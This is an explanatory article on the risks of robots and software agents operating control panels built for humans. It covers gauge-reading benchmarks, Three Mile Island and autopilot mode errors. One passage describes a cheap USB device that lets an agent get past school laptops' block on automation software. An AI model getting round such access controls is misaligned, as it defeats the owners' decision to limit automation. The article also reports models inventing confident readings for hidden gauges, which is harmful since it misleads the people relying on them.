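# Safety risks when embodied AI operates control panels designed for humans

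## How robots and software agents came to operate human control panels

A control panel is any set of displays and controls through which a person runs a machine or process, such as cockpit instruments, a ship's wheel, the screens in a plant's control room or the knobs on an electrical cabinet. Designers arranged these panels for the eyes and hands of people trained on the equipment. Robots and software agents have now begun to operate some of them in place of people, usually without any change to the panel. An AI system that reads a control panel and acts on it is an AI operator. If it does this through a robot body, it is also embodied AI, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world. Using AI operators is risky because a panel that a trained person can use safely may still mislead a machine, and a wrong input moves real rudders, valves and circuit breakers.

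### PIBOT, from the cockpit to the helm

PIBOT is a humanoid robot that the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) built to fly aircraft from the pilot's seat. On 23 July 2026, it steered a simulated ship at the South Korean navy's training command in Changwon. According to KAIST's *Prof. David Hyunchul Shim’s Team Successfully Demonstrates Naval Vessel Steering*, the officer on watch gave spoken orders such as "Rudder left 5 degrees, steady on 330 degrees!", which means to turn gently to port and then hold a heading of 330 degrees. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, interpreted the orders. PIBOT repeated each order aloud, which gives the officer a chance to catch a misheard number before the ship has turned far. It turned the wheel by hand, tracked the ship's motion and reported completion once the ship had reached the heading.

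The session lasted an hour and covered narrow waterways with heavy traffic, rough weather and night sailing. When KAIST announced the result, its team had not yet analysed response times or steering precision, and it gave no figures for either. *Faced with shrinking population, Korea's Navy tests humanoid helmsman* (Lee, 2026) quotes Commander Kim Hyeong-jun, the head of the navy's test evaluation group, who called the experiment an initial step toward analysing whether a robot can handle a ship "without any error". Three stages remain. The second uses a vessel that does not sail (a "ground test vessel" in KAIST's account, moored vessels in Lee's), the third is daytime navigation at sea, and the fourth is long-term navigation by day and night. A mistake in a simulator ashore does no damage, and the sea adds glare, vibration and wear that a simulator may leave out. The July test is therefore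 good evidence that PIBOT can follow helm orders, but it shows very little about how often the robot would get one wrong on a working ship.

The PIBOT project began in 2021 with aircraft, and *Toward Fully Autonomous Aviation* (Min, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of a humanoid pilot for cockpits built for people. David Hyunchul Shim, who leads the project, told Euronews that his group had built a simpler robot pilot in 2016 that could not learn from manuals. *Meet 'Pibot,' the humanoid robot that can safely pilot an airplane* reports that language models now let PIBOT take in flight manuals and emergency procedures as written for people. Outward-facing cameras track the state of the aircraft, and inward-facing cameras help the robot find the switches. KAIST's *Humanoid Robot Pilot PIBOT Wins Best Paper Award* shows the robot working the instruments and stick in a real KLA-100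 light aircraft and operating a simulator, but does not mention an actual flight.

The US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called ALIAS. New Atlas reports that its system accompanied a human pilot through basic manoeuvres in 2016 and landed a simulated Boeing 737 in 2017. *Denjin-Keikaku 2.0*, a paper from a 2025 aviation psychology symposium, proposes putting a humanoid robot in the cockpit of existing aircraft to support a pilot who flies alone.

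### Hands or pixels

One kind of AI operator, which includes PIBOT, is a robot that views a physical panel through cameras and moves the controls with its hands. The other kind, a computer-use agent, has no body. It receives screenshots of a computer and sends back mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. Much industrial equipment is now operated through a screen, so such an agent can in principle run a pump or an oven without a robot. Both kinds often use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, such as a description of what a panel shows or what to press next.

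*HIDAgent* (Bigham, 2026) describes a small device from Carnegie Mellon University that falls between a robot and a software agent. It connects an AI agent to other computers from the outside, using three off-the-shelf parts that together cost less than $30. One part captures the picture that the target computer sends to its monitor. Another, a microcontroller, plugs into the USB port and acts as an ordinary keyboard and mouse. The target computer needs no new software and has no way to distinguish the agent from a person typing. The same device worked with Windows, Mac, Android and iPhone.

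The build shows how closely these interfaces are designed around human speed and eyesight. Target devices mishandled commands that arrived too quickly, so Bigham added pauses of about a tenth of a second between them. To find its own cursor, the agent moved the mouse a known distance and compared screenshots from before and after, but the comparison also picked up the moving second hand of an on-screen clock. In informal trials with two models, both agents completed some steps of simple office tasks but located items poorly on large, high-resolution desktop screens. Newer models have since replaced those two, but the setup still fairly represents what a computer-use agent has to work with.

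### Why use the human panel at all

With a direct data connection, a machine would not need to read displays and press buttons. Often no such connection exists, or the people who want the automation cannot add one, partly because of cost. Freethink's *A robot pilot is ready to fly a real plane* notes that converting a large share of the world's hundreds of thousands of aircraft to fly themselves would be hugely expensive. A robot that fits the existing seat avoids the conversion. For the navy test, KAIST likewise stressed that PIBOT needs no change to existing vessel systems. Shim gave Euronews the general reason for this approach, saying that "all the things are built for humans".

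With software, the obstacle is more often access. Programs can expose their buttons and text fields to other programs through an application programming interface (API), a defined set of commands, but some platforms keep outside developers from using theirs. The hidden descriptions of buttons and text fields that do exist are also unreliable. Bigham cites surveys in which more than 90 percent of iPhone screens, Android screens and web pages had at least one error in these descriptions. The visible screen at least shows what the maker meant users to see.

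Wheeled robots cannot reach about 30 percent of inspection points in Chinese electrical substations, according to *我国拟制定标准推动人形机器人走进更多场景* (周, 2026), a Xinhua report on planned standards for humanoid robots. Robots with legs and arms of human proportions can reach places designed for people on foot.

"No permission to modify" deserves more suspicion than the other reasons on this list, because it can mean either that nobody has paid for an interface or that the owner decided against automation. In Bigham's example of the second case, school laptops block automation software but still accept an external keyboard, so an agent can use one to get around the school's policy. The same problem could arise in a plant, though this is a small inference from Bigham's example. If engineers allowed only manual operation of some function because they wanted a person to think before pressing, an AI operating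 the panel would meet every technical condition they set but defeat their purpose.

### What lies behind the panel

An AI operating a control panel sees only what the panel shows of the device that runs the machine. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (Abd Alrahman, Abratenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a plant that keeps liquid argon cold and extremely pure for a particle detector, in two containers of about 275 cubic metres each. Its control system has the usual layers: field inputs and outputs (the wiring to sensors and valves), programmable logic controllers, a supervisory system that gathers their data, operator screens, alarms, and software interlocks (rules in the control program that block an action under set conditions).

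Suppose that someone at a plant of this sort wants to stop the flow of liquid into a tank. The example is a simplified one, but the path is typical:

1. A level sensor in the tank produces an electrical signal, and an input module converts it into a number.
2. The controller, the device that runs the machine's control logic, reads that number over and over and compares it with its settings.
3. The supervisory system copies the number from the controller, stores it, raises an alarm if necessary and passes it to the screen.
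4. The operator reads the level on the screen and clicks "close" on the picture of the inlet valve.
5. The click travels back to the controller as a request. The control program checks whether the current mode allows manual commands and whether any interlock forbids this one.
6. If nothing stands in the way, the controller energises an output, a motor or a burst of compressed air moves the valve, and a switch on the valve signals its new position. That signal then climbs the same ladder to the screen.

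The screen can fail to match the plant at several points on this path. The number displayed is a copy that may be seconds old, or much older if a cable has failed. A click may reach the controller but have no effect because the machine is in the wrong mode. The valve may jam halfway. Some screens change the valve's colour when the command is sent, and others only when the position switch confirms the movement. The two look the same to anyone who does not know which rule the designer chose. An experienced operator may know the rule from training or hear the valve move. A computer-use agent has only the screen image and any documentation it was given. A robot nearby could in principle go and look at the valve.

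Hazardous plants commonly add a protection system beside this chain. It has its own sensors and its own means of shutting the process down, so it can act even when the controller, the panel and the operator are all wrong. Simpler equipment has fewer layers. A knob on an electrical cabinet may only close a contact in the circuit that trips a breaker, with no program in between to reject a bad command.

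### Read, know the mode, act, verify

Any single operation at a panel has four steps: the operator reads the displays, establishes which mode the machine is in, works the control, and checks that the action had its effect. A mode is a state of the machine that determines what a given control does, so the same action can have different effects in different modes. For a helm order, the operator reads the present heading, makes sure that the wheel and not the autopilot is steering, turns the wheel, and watches the compass until the ship settles. PIBOT's report of "steady on 330" gives the ship's heading, which is much more useful than a report that the wheel had turned because it confirms that the action had its effect.

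HIDAgent shows how easily an agent can miss a failed click. After each click, its microcontroller returns the message "success", which confirms only that the command went out. The agent has to check the next screenshot to find out whether the click landed on a button and whether the button did anything.

People have made mistakes in these four steps for as long as control panels have existed, and the discipline of human factors grew up around those mistakes. It studies how the design of equipment and work affects what people do, which at a control panel means how the layout, labels, alarms and modes lead operators into error. Its working assumption is that when several competent people press the same wrong button, the design is probably at fault. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023), an essay from Microsoft, recommends that designers of AI systems use the decades of research in fields such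 as human factors engineering. In accident statistics, "human factors" is used more loosely to mean human causes. *LeRAAT* (2025), which presents a language model that advises pilots in a flight simulator, cites a 2018 study linking human factors in this looser sense to about 75 percent of aviation accidents and incidents. That figure does not separate accidents involving bad panels from those involving tired or careless people.

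How much of this research applies to an AI operator depends on what causes each error. Fatigue does not affect an AI, but a label that fits two different switches probably could mislead one, since the ambiguity is on the panel. It is less clear whether errors caused by habit also apply. Shim told Euronews that human pilots bring habits from one aircraft to the next, which makes conversion difficult, whereas a robot could simply load the new type's configuration. Bigham's trials, however, suggest that software agents have something much like habits, acquired from training data. His agents made mistakes such as trying to open Firefox on an iPhone, and did better when he told them to consider which platform a screenshot came from before they acted.

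### What is at work in 2026

Most robots that now work with industrial panels only read them. Spot, the four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, makes inspection rounds through a plant, photographs instruments and sends the pictures to an AI model. On 8 April 2026, Boston Dynamics moved all customers of its learning inspection service to a Google model and added gauges to what the service can read, alongside sight glasses (windows that show a liquid level), digital displays and lever positions. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reports that the model had a 93 percent success rate on Google DeepMind's own instrument-reading test. Nuclear Engineering International reported that humanoid, four-legged and wheeled robots and drones inspect the Sanmen nuclear plant in China and take over manual instrument reading, while specialists make the decisions remotely.

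The well-publicized humanoid robot Hoxo does not yet operate control panels. The French nuclear fuel company Orano and the technology firm Capgemini placed it in the training school at Orano's Melox site for a four-month test. Nuclear Engineering International lists its tasks as handing over tools during maintenance, taking radiological samples and helping with radioactive drums.

A machine that only inspects a panel can still cause harm if a person trusts a wrong reading, but that person has to act on it and may first notice that the value makes no sense. When the machine also operates the controls, it can misread a gauge and switch a breaker without a person checking the reading.

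The clearest cases of robots that do act come from the Chinese power industry and are only months old. A September report on the news site Guangming Online, *变电站迎来新“员工” 人形机器人实现全流程自主电力作业* (李, 2026), describes a Unitree H2 humanoid working in a substation with software from the company Baweitong. The software takes the work ticket, which specifies what to operate and in which order, directly from the site's control system and converts it into steps. The robot walks to the right cabinet, recognises switches and indicator lights, works knobs and buttons with controlled force, and confirms the state of the equipment before and after each step. Staff can watch on a screen, stop the robot with one button or take over remotely. The arrangement is a hybrid, since the instructions arrive over a data connection but the robot operates the controls by hand. The report also lists the small link plates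 on substation cabinets among these controls. Such plates typically switch protective circuits in and out of service, so an error there could disable the equipment meant to catch other errors. The report reads much like a company announcement, and it names no substation and gives no number of operations or failures.

A second site is further from routine use. *这一川企首批“人形机器人员工”试岗* (刘 and 刘, 2026) reported in August that two humanoids were training at a gas-fired power station in Neijiang, Sichuan, to switch 6,000-volt equipment on and off. The plant's managers want people out of the equipment room because of the risk of electric arcs and of workers stepping into a live bay by mistake. At the time, the robots were practising moving through the narrow aisles between cabinets without touching them, and the company expected them to start work in November.

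Chinese orders for robots are large, but mostly for jobs other than operating control panels. *电网引入具身智能，机器人上岗解放高危人力还有多远* (林, 2026) reports that State Grid, the bigger of China's two main grid companies, planned to buy about 8,500 robots in 2026 for some 6.8 billion yuan. The plan covers 5,000 four-legged robots, 3,000 two-armed inspection robots and only 500 humanoids, about 6 percent of the total, for work on live equipment. Wang Yongli, an energy researcher interviewed for the article, expects robots to spread first in inspection and temperature measurement. The article treats live operation, complex repair and sudden faults as technically harder.

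By November, assessments had become more cautious. Industry insiders in *机器人投入电力现场* (林, 2026) described the whole field as still in small trials and several years away from use at scale. At a competition on realistic power-industry tasks, many teams failed at opening and closing cabinet doors. Liang Shouyu, an AI specialist at China Southern Power Grid, blamed weak decision-making over long sequences of steps, and said that many demonstrations on the market follow movements that programmers fixed in advance. He also doubted the September substation's safeguard of remote human backup, which he said will not be possible for every robot when hundreds or thousands are online.

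## Reading gauges, lights and displays

An operator can misread a panel, for instance by taking 70 for 80 on a pressure gauge. An operator can also read the panel correctly and still be wrong about the machine, because the panel is misleading. In the best-known case of this, trained people read an indicator light correctly but misjudged the state of the plant, and the reactor was damaged beyond repair. Both kinds of error leave the operator with a false belief and probably lead to a wrong action, but better cameras and better models reduce only misreading.

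### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a pump that supplied cooling water stopped at the second reactor of Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling water under enough pressure to stop it from boiling. When the pressure had dropped far enough, the control system cut the electric power that held the valve open. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open.

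During the Three Mile Island accident, a control room light indicated that the power to a valve was off, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators relied on the light, "did not heed other indications" and did not know that the valve was still open. It stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. According to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, some 32,000 gallons (about 120,000 litres) of coolant escaped in the first 100 minutes, over a third of what the cooling system held. The operators could have stopped the loss at any time by closing a backup valve.

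Another instrument reinforced the mistake. No gauge showed how much water covered the reactor core, so the operators judged it from the water level in the pressurizer. As the pressure fell, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level there looked high while the system was emptying. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, the instruments indicated that too much water was entering the reactor, so the operators did not replace the lost water. The fuel overheated and part of the core melted.

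The plant had installed the light as a safety improvement after the valve stuck open in an incident a year earlier, the President's Commission reports. The light was aimed at the right problem, but it showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's actual position.

Fourteen seconds into the same accident, an operator noted that the emergency feedwater pumps were running but missed two lights showing that a valve was closed on each of their lines. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the lights. Both lights were correct, so looking more carefully would have helped, unlike with the relief valve's light.

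### Commands shown in place of states

The light showed that a command had been sent, but operators expect it to show the equipment's actual state. A plant screen has the same fault if it changes a valve's colour as soon as the command goes out. A lift's call button also shows only the command, but the person pressing it soon finds out whether a lift is coming. In a control room, the operator may be far from the valve and have only the light to go by.

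Designers build displays like this because the command already exists as an electrical signal in the control circuit, and showing it takes little more than a lamp and a wire. Showing the valve's position requires mounting a switch on the valve, often in a hot or radioactive place, and running a cable back. Even then, the switch only shows where the moving part is, and a worn valve can leak even when closed. A temperature or flow measurement in the pipe beyond the valve is a better indication of whether anything is getting through, which is what the operator wants to know.

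An AI operator looking at the 1979 panel could find the light, read its label and report its state correctly, yet still wrongly conclude, as the human operators did, that the valve had closed. Tests of instrument reading cannot detect this failure because they grade a model against the value on the instrument.

One possible advantage of an AI operator is that, given the wiring diagrams, it could look up what drives each light before relying on it. This works only if the diagrams exist and match the plant as built.

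In *Bring Buttons Back*, Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues (2026) propose changing the panel instead. The automated system would physically move its own switches and buttons, as a mixing desk moves its motorised sliders, so that each switch both takes commands and shows the present state. This would fix the fault only if the switch moved in response to a sensor on the machine. If it moved in response to the outgoing command, it could show "closed" when the machine was still open, and would be even more likely to mislead people and camera-based systems.

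### Stuck sensors, missing units and floods of alarms

A failed sensor can freeze at its last value, which looks like a steady process on the panel. An operator can't tell the two apart from one screenshot, but a history of the value can help because real measurements usually fluctuate slightly. Displays that hide the machine's mode mislead in a similar way, because the number looks complete without it.

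When a log kept by an AI model shows constant pressure, the pressure may be constant, the sensor may have stuck, or the model may be repeating an earlier reading. *Lost in Motion* (Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from OpenAI and Google on 54 videos of three kinds of instrument, filmed while a testing machine moved their indicators at known speeds. Some models reported the same value repeatedly while the needle moved, or held one value for several samples and then jumped to another. The models could read a digital clock in the same video almost perfectly. Only GPT-5.4 Thinking met the accuracy threshold, and only in two settings of one instrument. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, but anyone using one for continuous monitoring would have to repeat the test on it.

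Missing units cause large errors with no visible sign of trouble. A display that shows "150" might mean 150 pounds per square inch (psi) or 150 kilopascals, and the first is almost seven times the second. A person who works at the plant knows which unit applies, but a model has to infer it from nearby text. If the label has worn off, the model can easily produce a plausible but incorrect unit.

A flood of alarms gives the operator too much information. One broken part can push dozens of measurements past their limits, and each raises its own alarm. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes alarms ringing and warning lights flashing at Three Mile Island while the staff did not realise that the reactor was losing coolant. Goedicke and colleagues add that a line-by-line printer delivered status updates too slowly for real-time decisions.

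An AI operator should have one advantage here, because it can read a list of 200 alarms in seconds and does not get flustered. But it cannot speed up the printer, and it still has to work out which alarm is the cause and which are consequences. Crowded screens are also hard for models to read. *GUIOpsBench* (2026) tested seven models on the dense screens that people use to run cloud computing services. The models averaged an F1 score of 0.456 when describing a whole console, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and invented items. The benchmark excluded the strongest models because they took over 35 seconds per step. The best current models would probably score higher, but that delay would be a problem in an emergency.

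### What a second measurement adds

In all of these faults, the image does not show the true state of the machine, so a sharper camera or a better model cannot recover it. The missing information has to come from an independent measurement, one that is not affected by whatever made the first one wrong.

Establishing that readings are independent takes some care. In a typical plant, the number on the screen, the trend chart beside it and the high-level alarm may all come from one sensor. If the sensor sticks, all three will still agree, and comparing them will falsely reassure the operator. For the relief valve, a thermometer on the discharge pipe would have been a good independent check, because hot water and steam heat the pipe only when they pass through it.

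The operators at Three Mile Island had evidence of this kind. A recent BTW Media account lists drain piping that was hotter than normal, rising radiation in the reactor building, a filling sump (the pit that collects leaked water) and falling coolant pressure. None of these depended on the light. The operators believed the light anyway, so a second measurement is not enough. Someone also has to decide in advance what to do when it disagrees with the indicator.

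An operator cannot tell from two conflicting measurements alone which one is wrong, but often does not need to, because one of the possible responses would do little harm even if it proved unnecessary. At Three Mile Island, closing the backup valve would have done little harm if the relief valve had already shut, and would have saved the reactor if it had not. An AI operator could follow a written rule such as "if the pipe is hot, treat the valve as open, whatever the light shows." Without such a rule, a model might well explain the conflict away, as the operators did, though no test described here shows whether it would.

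### How a model reads a dial

Misreading is the part of the problem that better models can fix. To read a round gauge, a model has to find the right instrument in the picture, locate the needle and the two ends of the scale, estimate how far along the scale the needle stands, and convert that proportion into a number with a unit. For an evenly spaced scale:

reading = lowest mark + (needle angle ÷ full sweep) × (highest mark − lowest mark)

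On a gauge that runs from 0 to 10 bar over 270 degrees, a needle 189 degrees past zero is 70% of the way around the scale and indicates 7 bar. A model that misplaces the needle by 5 degrees is off by about 0.2 bar, which is often harmless. But many gauges have a second ring of numbers in psi, on which the same needle points to about 100. A model that takes the number from the psi ring and the unit from the bar ring will report 100 bar, more than 14 times the true pressure. A plain accuracy percentage counts both errors equally.

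Vision-language models are much better at reading the text on an instrument than at judging its geometry. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025), from the FlagEval team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, tested 18 models on 2,442 pictures of instruments. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the unit correctly in 96 percent of the real photographs but got the value right in only 31 percent. Models confused adjacent tick marks and misjudged where the pointer was. One model answered 10:10 for 73 percent of the real clock photographs. The team attributes this to bias from the model's language side, and clocks in advertisements also usually show 10:10.

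Asking those models to reason for longer hardly helped, because more reasoning can't correct a needle position that the model misread at the start. Measuring on the image does help. Graesser and Xu describe agentic vision, in which Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 zooms in on the gauge, marks points on it, and runs a short program to compute proportions and intervals. The model then uses its general knowledge to interpret the result.

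### How often models get it right

On Google DeepMind's test, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 succeeded 93 percent of the time with agentic vision and 86 percent without it. The previous version, 1.5, succeeded 23 percent of the time. Some secondary reports give 98 percent for version 1.6, but DeepMind's announcement, by Graesser and Xu, gives 93.

Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the successor reads instruments more accurately than the models they compared it with. They expanded the test to ten types of instrument, including rulers, liquid thermometers and digital displays. Scores on the expanded test cannot be compared with the 93 percent, because digital displays are much easier to read than dials and some of the other types may be harder. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical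 work, which includes settings where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. That would include many of the panels that companies hope robots will operate.

Other research groups report accuracies from about 25 percent to more than 90 percent, partly because they count different things as correct. In *Towards Robust Industrial Control Interpretation Through Comparative Analysis of Vision–Language Models*, Izquierdo-Domenech, Linares-Pellicer and colleagues (2025) tested models on 249 pictures of industrial controls from the internet. They counted a gauge reading as correct if it was within 5 percent, and by that standard the best models read 91.0 percent of gauges correctly. On a 0 to 10 bar gauge, 5 percent of the scale is half a bar. They note that safety-critical systems typically require a tolerance of 1 to 2 percent.

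The group's results for switches and selector knobs matter more for an AI that will operate the panel. The best model identified the position of only 78.7 percent of them after training on 50 pictures of industrial controls, up from 67.2 percent before. Switches with two or three positions were harder to read than continuous scales, probably partly because a near miss on a gauge falls within the grading tolerance, while a near miss on a selector counts as wrong. Most of the errors were between positions that look alike, such as neighbouring ones on a dial with worn labels. Near misses matter on real machines too, because "manual" and "automatic" may be a few degrees apart on a knob, and a reading halfway between them is useless.

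*InSituMeasure* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets a much harder test, with 2,922 tasks based on real industrial monitoring images that include the dirt, haze, odd camera angles and neighbouring equipment missing from cleaner pictures. The best of 24 general-purpose models gave both the right value and the right unit in 25.7 percent of cases. Camera angle alone accounted for 20.7 percent of the wrong values, and combinations of disturbances for 37.1 percent. On oil-level gauges, many models answered with stray words from the scene, such as "STOP".

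The most worrying result in that study is that models often gave a confident value for gauges that nobody could read because something hid the needle or the scale. The correct response was to decline. A missing reading would normally make a supervisor or a control program stop and check, but an invented one goes straight into the next decision. An AI operator's ability to decline may therefore matter more than a few extra points of accuracy.

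Despite the low scores on realistic scenes, machines can do much better when trained on the specific kind of panel. *PUO-Bench* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a large gap between off-the-shelf models and models trained on pictures of appliance panels. The dataset behind it contains about 19,000 panel images and 430,000 questions with answers. Older systems built for one job also do well. The Valencia paper cites one for robots that detects the gauge, scale and needle in separate steps, each of which engineers can check, and reads with a relative error under 2 percent. A plant with 40 gauges of three types could train or build a reader for those three types and test it on all 40 gauges before use.

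Lin and colleagues also propose a privacy arrangement that creates a safety risk. A small model on the device describes the panel in words, and a larger model in the cloud selects an action from that description without receiving the picture. If the small model misreads a label, the larger one cannot detect the error. The same weakness exists wherever one model reads the panel and another plans.

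The newest general models are much better at interpreting images, but visual perception is still their most common source of error. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models, including the leading ones from November 2026, on 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions are not about industrial gauges, but some involve pointers, arrows and charts. Visual perception errors made up 73 percent of the wrong answers, and the most common kind was misjudging a position, direction or path in an image. More reasoning raised one Google model's consistency from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical questions, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on vision questions.

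### Ten gauges in a row

An inspection round or start-up procedure usually involves more than one gauge. Suppose a model reads each gauge correctly 93 percent of the time and its errors are independent. It would complete ten readings without an error about 48 percent of the time (0.93^10). Raising that to 95 percent would require about 99.5 percent accuracy on each reading.

In practice the errors are not independent, so 48 percent is only a reference point. If fog on the camera lens causes errors throughout one round, more of the other rounds will be error-free at the same overall accuracy. With 93 percent accuracy on each gauge, the share of perfect rounds could be anywhere from 30 to 93 percent, depending on how the errors are distributed across rounds. An operator would have to measure that share by testing whole rounds.

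Having the model read each gauge three times and take the majority helps less than it would if the readings were independent, because all three come from the same picture and the same model. With independent readings, two or more would be wrong only 1.4 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a single reading. But if glare hides the tip of the needle, it affects all three readings, which differ only through small random variation in how the model composes its answer. Izquierdo-Domenech and colleagues found that misreadings "are not random" and mostly come from recurrent causes, such as glare, shadows and needles that overlap with thick tick marks.

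Kelly and colleagues put every question to each model six times, so their results show how much repetition helps. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. If its errors were independent, at least one of four tries would be right practically always, and all four would be right about 91.5 percent of the time. The measured figures were 97.9 and 97.5 percent, because the model got a few questions wrong almost every time and nearly all the others right almost every time. For an AI operator, three matching answers from a strong model are therefore little better evidence of what a gauge shows than one answer. Weaker models vary more between tries and gain more from repetition. The lowest-ranked model went from 68.7 percent on one try to 83.6 percent with at least one success in four, though independent errors would have given 99 percent.

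Changing the picture is a better way to use a second try. Each exam question came in four closely related versions, and when a leading model failed on any of the four, it usually failed on only one. A robot could therefore step to the side and photograph the gauge again, which would also move the glare. The benefit for gauges is inferred from exam questions, but it would be easy to test. A computer-use agent can instead enlarge part of the screen or open another page that shows the same value.

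Evidence on using a different model as the checker is mixed. Kelly and colleagues found that 15 of 18 models failed on the same version of a question in one group of four related questions. But they had selected the questions because models failed on them, which makes shared failures more likely. *HumanVQA* (2026) used ordinary picture questions and found less overlap. Of 518 questions that nearly all people answered correctly, eleven strong models all solved 261, and nine or more of the models failed on only two. A second model would therefore catch many of the first one's errors, although it cannot read a needle that the photograph does not show.

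## When the same control does different things in different modes

An operator can read every number on a panel correctly and still do harm, because what a key does may depend on the machine's mode. For example, when caps lock is on, a person who presses the right keys for a password gets the wrong letters, even though the keyboard is working as designed. They can simply retype the password, but a similar mistake on an autopilot or a plant screen may move something before the operator can correct it.

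### Mode error, mode confusion and automation surprise

The psychologist Donald Norman used the term mode error for an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the current one. Mode confusion is the false belief that often leads to such an action. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) describes it as a mismatch between the machine's actual state and the operator's mental model, or working idea of how the machine behaves. An automation surprise occurs when the machine does something the operator did not expect. The term is associated with Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline pilots and their autopilots. A Carnegie Mellon project page, CMU SODA's *A Formal Approach to the Analysis of Human-Machine Interaction*, treats such surprises as a possible result of mode confusion.

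A pump that circulates warm water might have a valve that lets in hot water and a panel with an "up" key and a water temperature display. In automatic mode, each press of "up" raises the temperature target by one degree, and the controller adjusts the valve to reach it. In manual mode, each press opens the valve by another 10 percentage points, and the valve stays there.

An operator who thinks this pump is in automatic when it is in manual has mode confusion, even before touching anything. Pressing "up" five times to raise the temperature by five degrees is then a mode error, because in manual those presses open the valve by 50 points. The automation surprise comes when the operator sees the temperature pass the intended value and keep rising, but if nobody is watching by then, the water overheats unnoticed.

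The three do not always occur together. An operator may know that the pump is in manual and still press "up" five times out of habit, which is a mode error without mode confusion. A clearer mode display would do little for that operator, but a limit on how far the valve can open would reduce the harm with or without mode confusion.

### How a panel can hide the difference

The NASA memorandum *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani, Heymann and colleagues, 2000) sets out a mathematical way to find such traps in advance. It describes the machine as a set of states, with arrows for the actions and events that move it from one state to another. A second, usually simpler, diagram of the same machine represents the operator's knowledge. The machine, the operator's knowledge, the task and the interface all have to match.

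In simplified form, the panel is inadequate for a task if the machine has two states, s1 and s2, and the operator has an action, a, such that:

display(s1) = display(s2), but result(s1, a) ≠ result(s2, a)

and the difference in results matters to the task. The pump fails this test:

| State of the pump | Display | Result of pressing "up" once |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, target 60°C | 60°C | The target rises to 61°C |
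| Manual, valve 20 percent open | 60°C | The valve opens to 30 percent |

The operator cannot tell which row applies from this display, however carefully they look. An operator who watched the pump from the start could remember the mode, but one who arrived later would have no way to know it. Adding the word "AUTO" or "MANUAL" to the display would fix this.

What an operator needs to know depends on the task. In one of the memorandum's examples, a small machine can reach the same final state by different routes, depending on an internal condition. An operator who only has to reach that state can ignore the condition, but one who has to use a particular route must see it before acting. Similarly, the pump's display is good enough for an operator who only has to press a stop key that works the same way in both modes. A plant owner who gives an AI operator new jobs on an old panel would therefore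 have to repeat the analysis for each job.

A good display also does not help an operator who does not understand how the machine's modes work. Someone who sees "MANUAL" but does not know that it changes what the "up" key does will make the same mistake as before. An AI operator can learn what the key does in each mode from the instruction manual, but it has to get the pump's current mode from the panel or another live source.

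In real machines, such differences can be harder to spot. Degani and colleagues studied an airliner's autopilot in a flight simulator. The pilot selects a target altitude with a dial, and as the aircraft approaches that altitude, the autopilot automatically switches into a "capture" mode that levels the aircraft off. Wang and Pinto cite such indirect mode changes, which happen without an explicit command from the user, as a common design flaw behind mode confusion. They also cite missing feedback and machines that behave the same way in all but one or a few modes.

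The capture begins when the remaining distance to the target altitude has shrunk to:

distance = (vertical speed)² ÷ (2 × acceleration during the level-off)

If the autopilot levels off with a gentle acceleration of 0.05 g, an aircraft climbing toward 10,000 feet at 3,000 feet per minute starts its capture at about 9,220 feet. At 1,500 feet per minute, the capture starts at about 9,810 feet. In either case, suppose the pilot turns the dial back to 9,500 feet when the aircraft reaches 9,850 feet. On the faster climb, 9,500 feet is above the point where the capture began, so the autopilot takes it as the new target. On the slower climb, 9,500 feet is below that point, so the autopilot continues to climb with no altitude at which to stop.

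The displays described in the memorandum show the mode, the selected and current altitudes, and the selected vertical speed, but not the altitude at which the capture began. In the last seconds before levelling off, the pilot has to remember that altitude or work it out.

Engineers can search for these traps with a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach. Wang and Pinto review studies that did this for flight guidance modes. They note that extracting an accurate mental model from a human operator remains hard, and mention a proposal to build one from questionnaires. Extracting one from an AI operator might be easier, because engineers could question it about thousands of simulated panel states overnight. But its answers might not match what it does when it operates the panel, so they would have to test its actions as well.

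### Air Inter 148

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 carrying 96 people flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of them. The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) traces the crash to a descent that began at the correct distance from the airport but was far too steep, at 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800.

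The pilots set the descent with a dial on the autopilot panel, and a small window displayed the value. In one mode the number was a flight path angle in degrees, and in the other it was a vertical speed in hundreds of feet per minute. The captain had briefed an angle of 3.3 degrees. According to *Airbus A320-111*, an account by the US aviation regulator (FAA), the window would have shown "-3.3" for that angle and "-33" for a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft lost roughly 2,400 feet and hit the ground about 45 seconds after the descent began. At the normal rate, it would have lost 600 feet in that time.

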